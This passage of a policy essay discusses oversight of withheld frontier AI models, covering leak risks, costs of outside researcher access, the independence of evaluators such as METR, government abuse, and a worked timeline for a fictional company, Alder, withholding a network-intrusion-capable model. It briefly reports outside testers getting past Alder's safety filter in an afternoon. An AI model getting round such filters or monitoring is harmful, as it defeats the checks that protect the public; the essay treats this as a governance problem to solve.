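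### Leaks, cost, capture and government abuse

Executives may object that these proposals would help rivals and hostile states. Kokotajlo replies that he expects foreign spies to find out anyway, and that safety arguments and test scores don't help anyone build a model faster. The point about spies doesn't apply to smaller companies, but a score reveals far less than a method or a set of weights, which none of the proposals would publish. Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier. If one in a thousand misused it each year, there would be ten cases, some of them attempts at distillation. Monitoring and limits on use would contain most of that damage.

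The cost of giving outsiders access depends on what they do with the model. Suppose each of 10,000 researchers used five million input tokens and one million output tokens a month to study it. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos 5.2, this would cost $9.6 million a year, or about 75 minutes of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If they instead worked with the model as intensively as the median OpenAI researcher does, at more than $600 a day, the cost for 250 working days would be at least $1.5 billion. Companies could reasonably provide free access for studying a model and charge for working with it this intensively. Logs, approvals and evaluators would cost much less, though they would slow staff down.

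It is harder to keep overseers from becoming too close to the people they oversee. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also thinks METR has too few people. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but banks can't remove those supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

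Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that can stay only as long as the company likes has to consider whether it will be invited back, even if it accepts no payment. But METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold is evidence against the stronger claim that it can't check Anthropic at all. It would also be hard to find many people who understand frontier models and have no friends in the industry.

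A law could make evaluators more independent by giving them a right of access that companies can't withdraw, paying them from a levy on all large developers, and rotating them between companies. OpenAI's protocol already includes disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. In the longer run, it would help to create the research commons Konwinski proposes, where scientists could use public and philanthropic money to work on frontier models without joining one of the companies that make them. Konwinski admits that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but it would produce experts whose careers didn't depend on those laboratories.

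Governments can also abuse oversight. In the summer of 2026, the White House approved customers for GPT-5.6 one by one and kept its testing framework secret. A regulator that can renew restrictions could use that power to punish a company whose models displeased the president, or agree to keep a model off the market in return for access to it. The body that approves withholding should therefore work under a published law, give written reasons and answer to a court, and its members should not report to the head of government. Officials who use a withheld model should have their use logged and restricted to the same purposes as that of the company's executives.

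### A worked decision

Suppose a law like this exists, and an imaginary company, Alder, has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. An independent panel decides whether Alder may withhold the model.

| Day | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | Alder gives notice that staff will soon use a new model, with early test scores and a list of planned uses | The panel and the embedded evaluators |
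| 0 | Fifty employees start using the model under close monitoring | The same |
| 12 | The evaluators confirm that it can break into a well-defended test network | The same |
| 14 | Alder announces the model, its general abilities and its wish to withhold it | Everyone |
| 20 | The panel approves the restriction until day 134 and sets the permitted uses | Everyone |
| 30 | The first 150 partners begin looking for flaws | Everyone |
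| 41 | A reviewer admits a water company that Alder had rejected | The applicant, with a public summary |
| 75 | A check of the logs finds an improper request | The panel, with a public summary |
| 120 | Alder asks for more time | Everyone |
| 134 | The panel grants one extension of 45 days | Everyone |
| 179 | The restriction expires | Everyone |

The public learns about the model two weeks after staff start using it, compared with six weeks for Mythos Preview. The panel learns about it two weeks before staff start. On day 20, the panel allows Alder to use the model for security, safety research and ordinary programming. Alder may not use it to develop a successor until the evaluators have finished their alignment tests, because giving defenders a head start doesn't justify letting the company get ahead in research.

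Alder had turned down the water company, which serves two million people, because it has only three security staff. In an appeal that takes six days, the reviewer finds that Alder's published criteria require the ability to repair flaws, not a team of any particular size, and that the company's suppliers have agreed to do the repairs.

On day 75, a reviewer finds that Alder's chief executive has asked the model for the weaknesses of three legislators who support a bill Alder opposes. The permitted purposes exclude political work, so nobody has to prove that the chief executive was planning anything illegal. The panel suspends the chief executive's access and publishes a short account without the legislators' names.

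By day 120, the partners have known about 9,000 serious flaws for three months. Repairing them all at a steady rate would take nine months, so 6,000 are still open. Alder has also built a filter to block dangerous requests, but outside testers got past it in an afternoon. The panel accepts both facts as reasons for more time. But it refuses Alder's request for six months because the company gave no evidence that the filter would take that long, and it keeps the limit on AI research in place because the alignment tests are unfinished.

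A new filter passes the same testers' checks on day 165, and Alder puts the model on public sale on day 179. Vetted defenders keep access to the unfiltered version under the published criteria. If the new filter had also failed, the public would still have had no access on day 179, and most of Alder's staff would have lost access too. Alder could have kept helping its partners with repairs, but it would have had to give a new notice, with new evidence, before anyone at the company used the model for other work.
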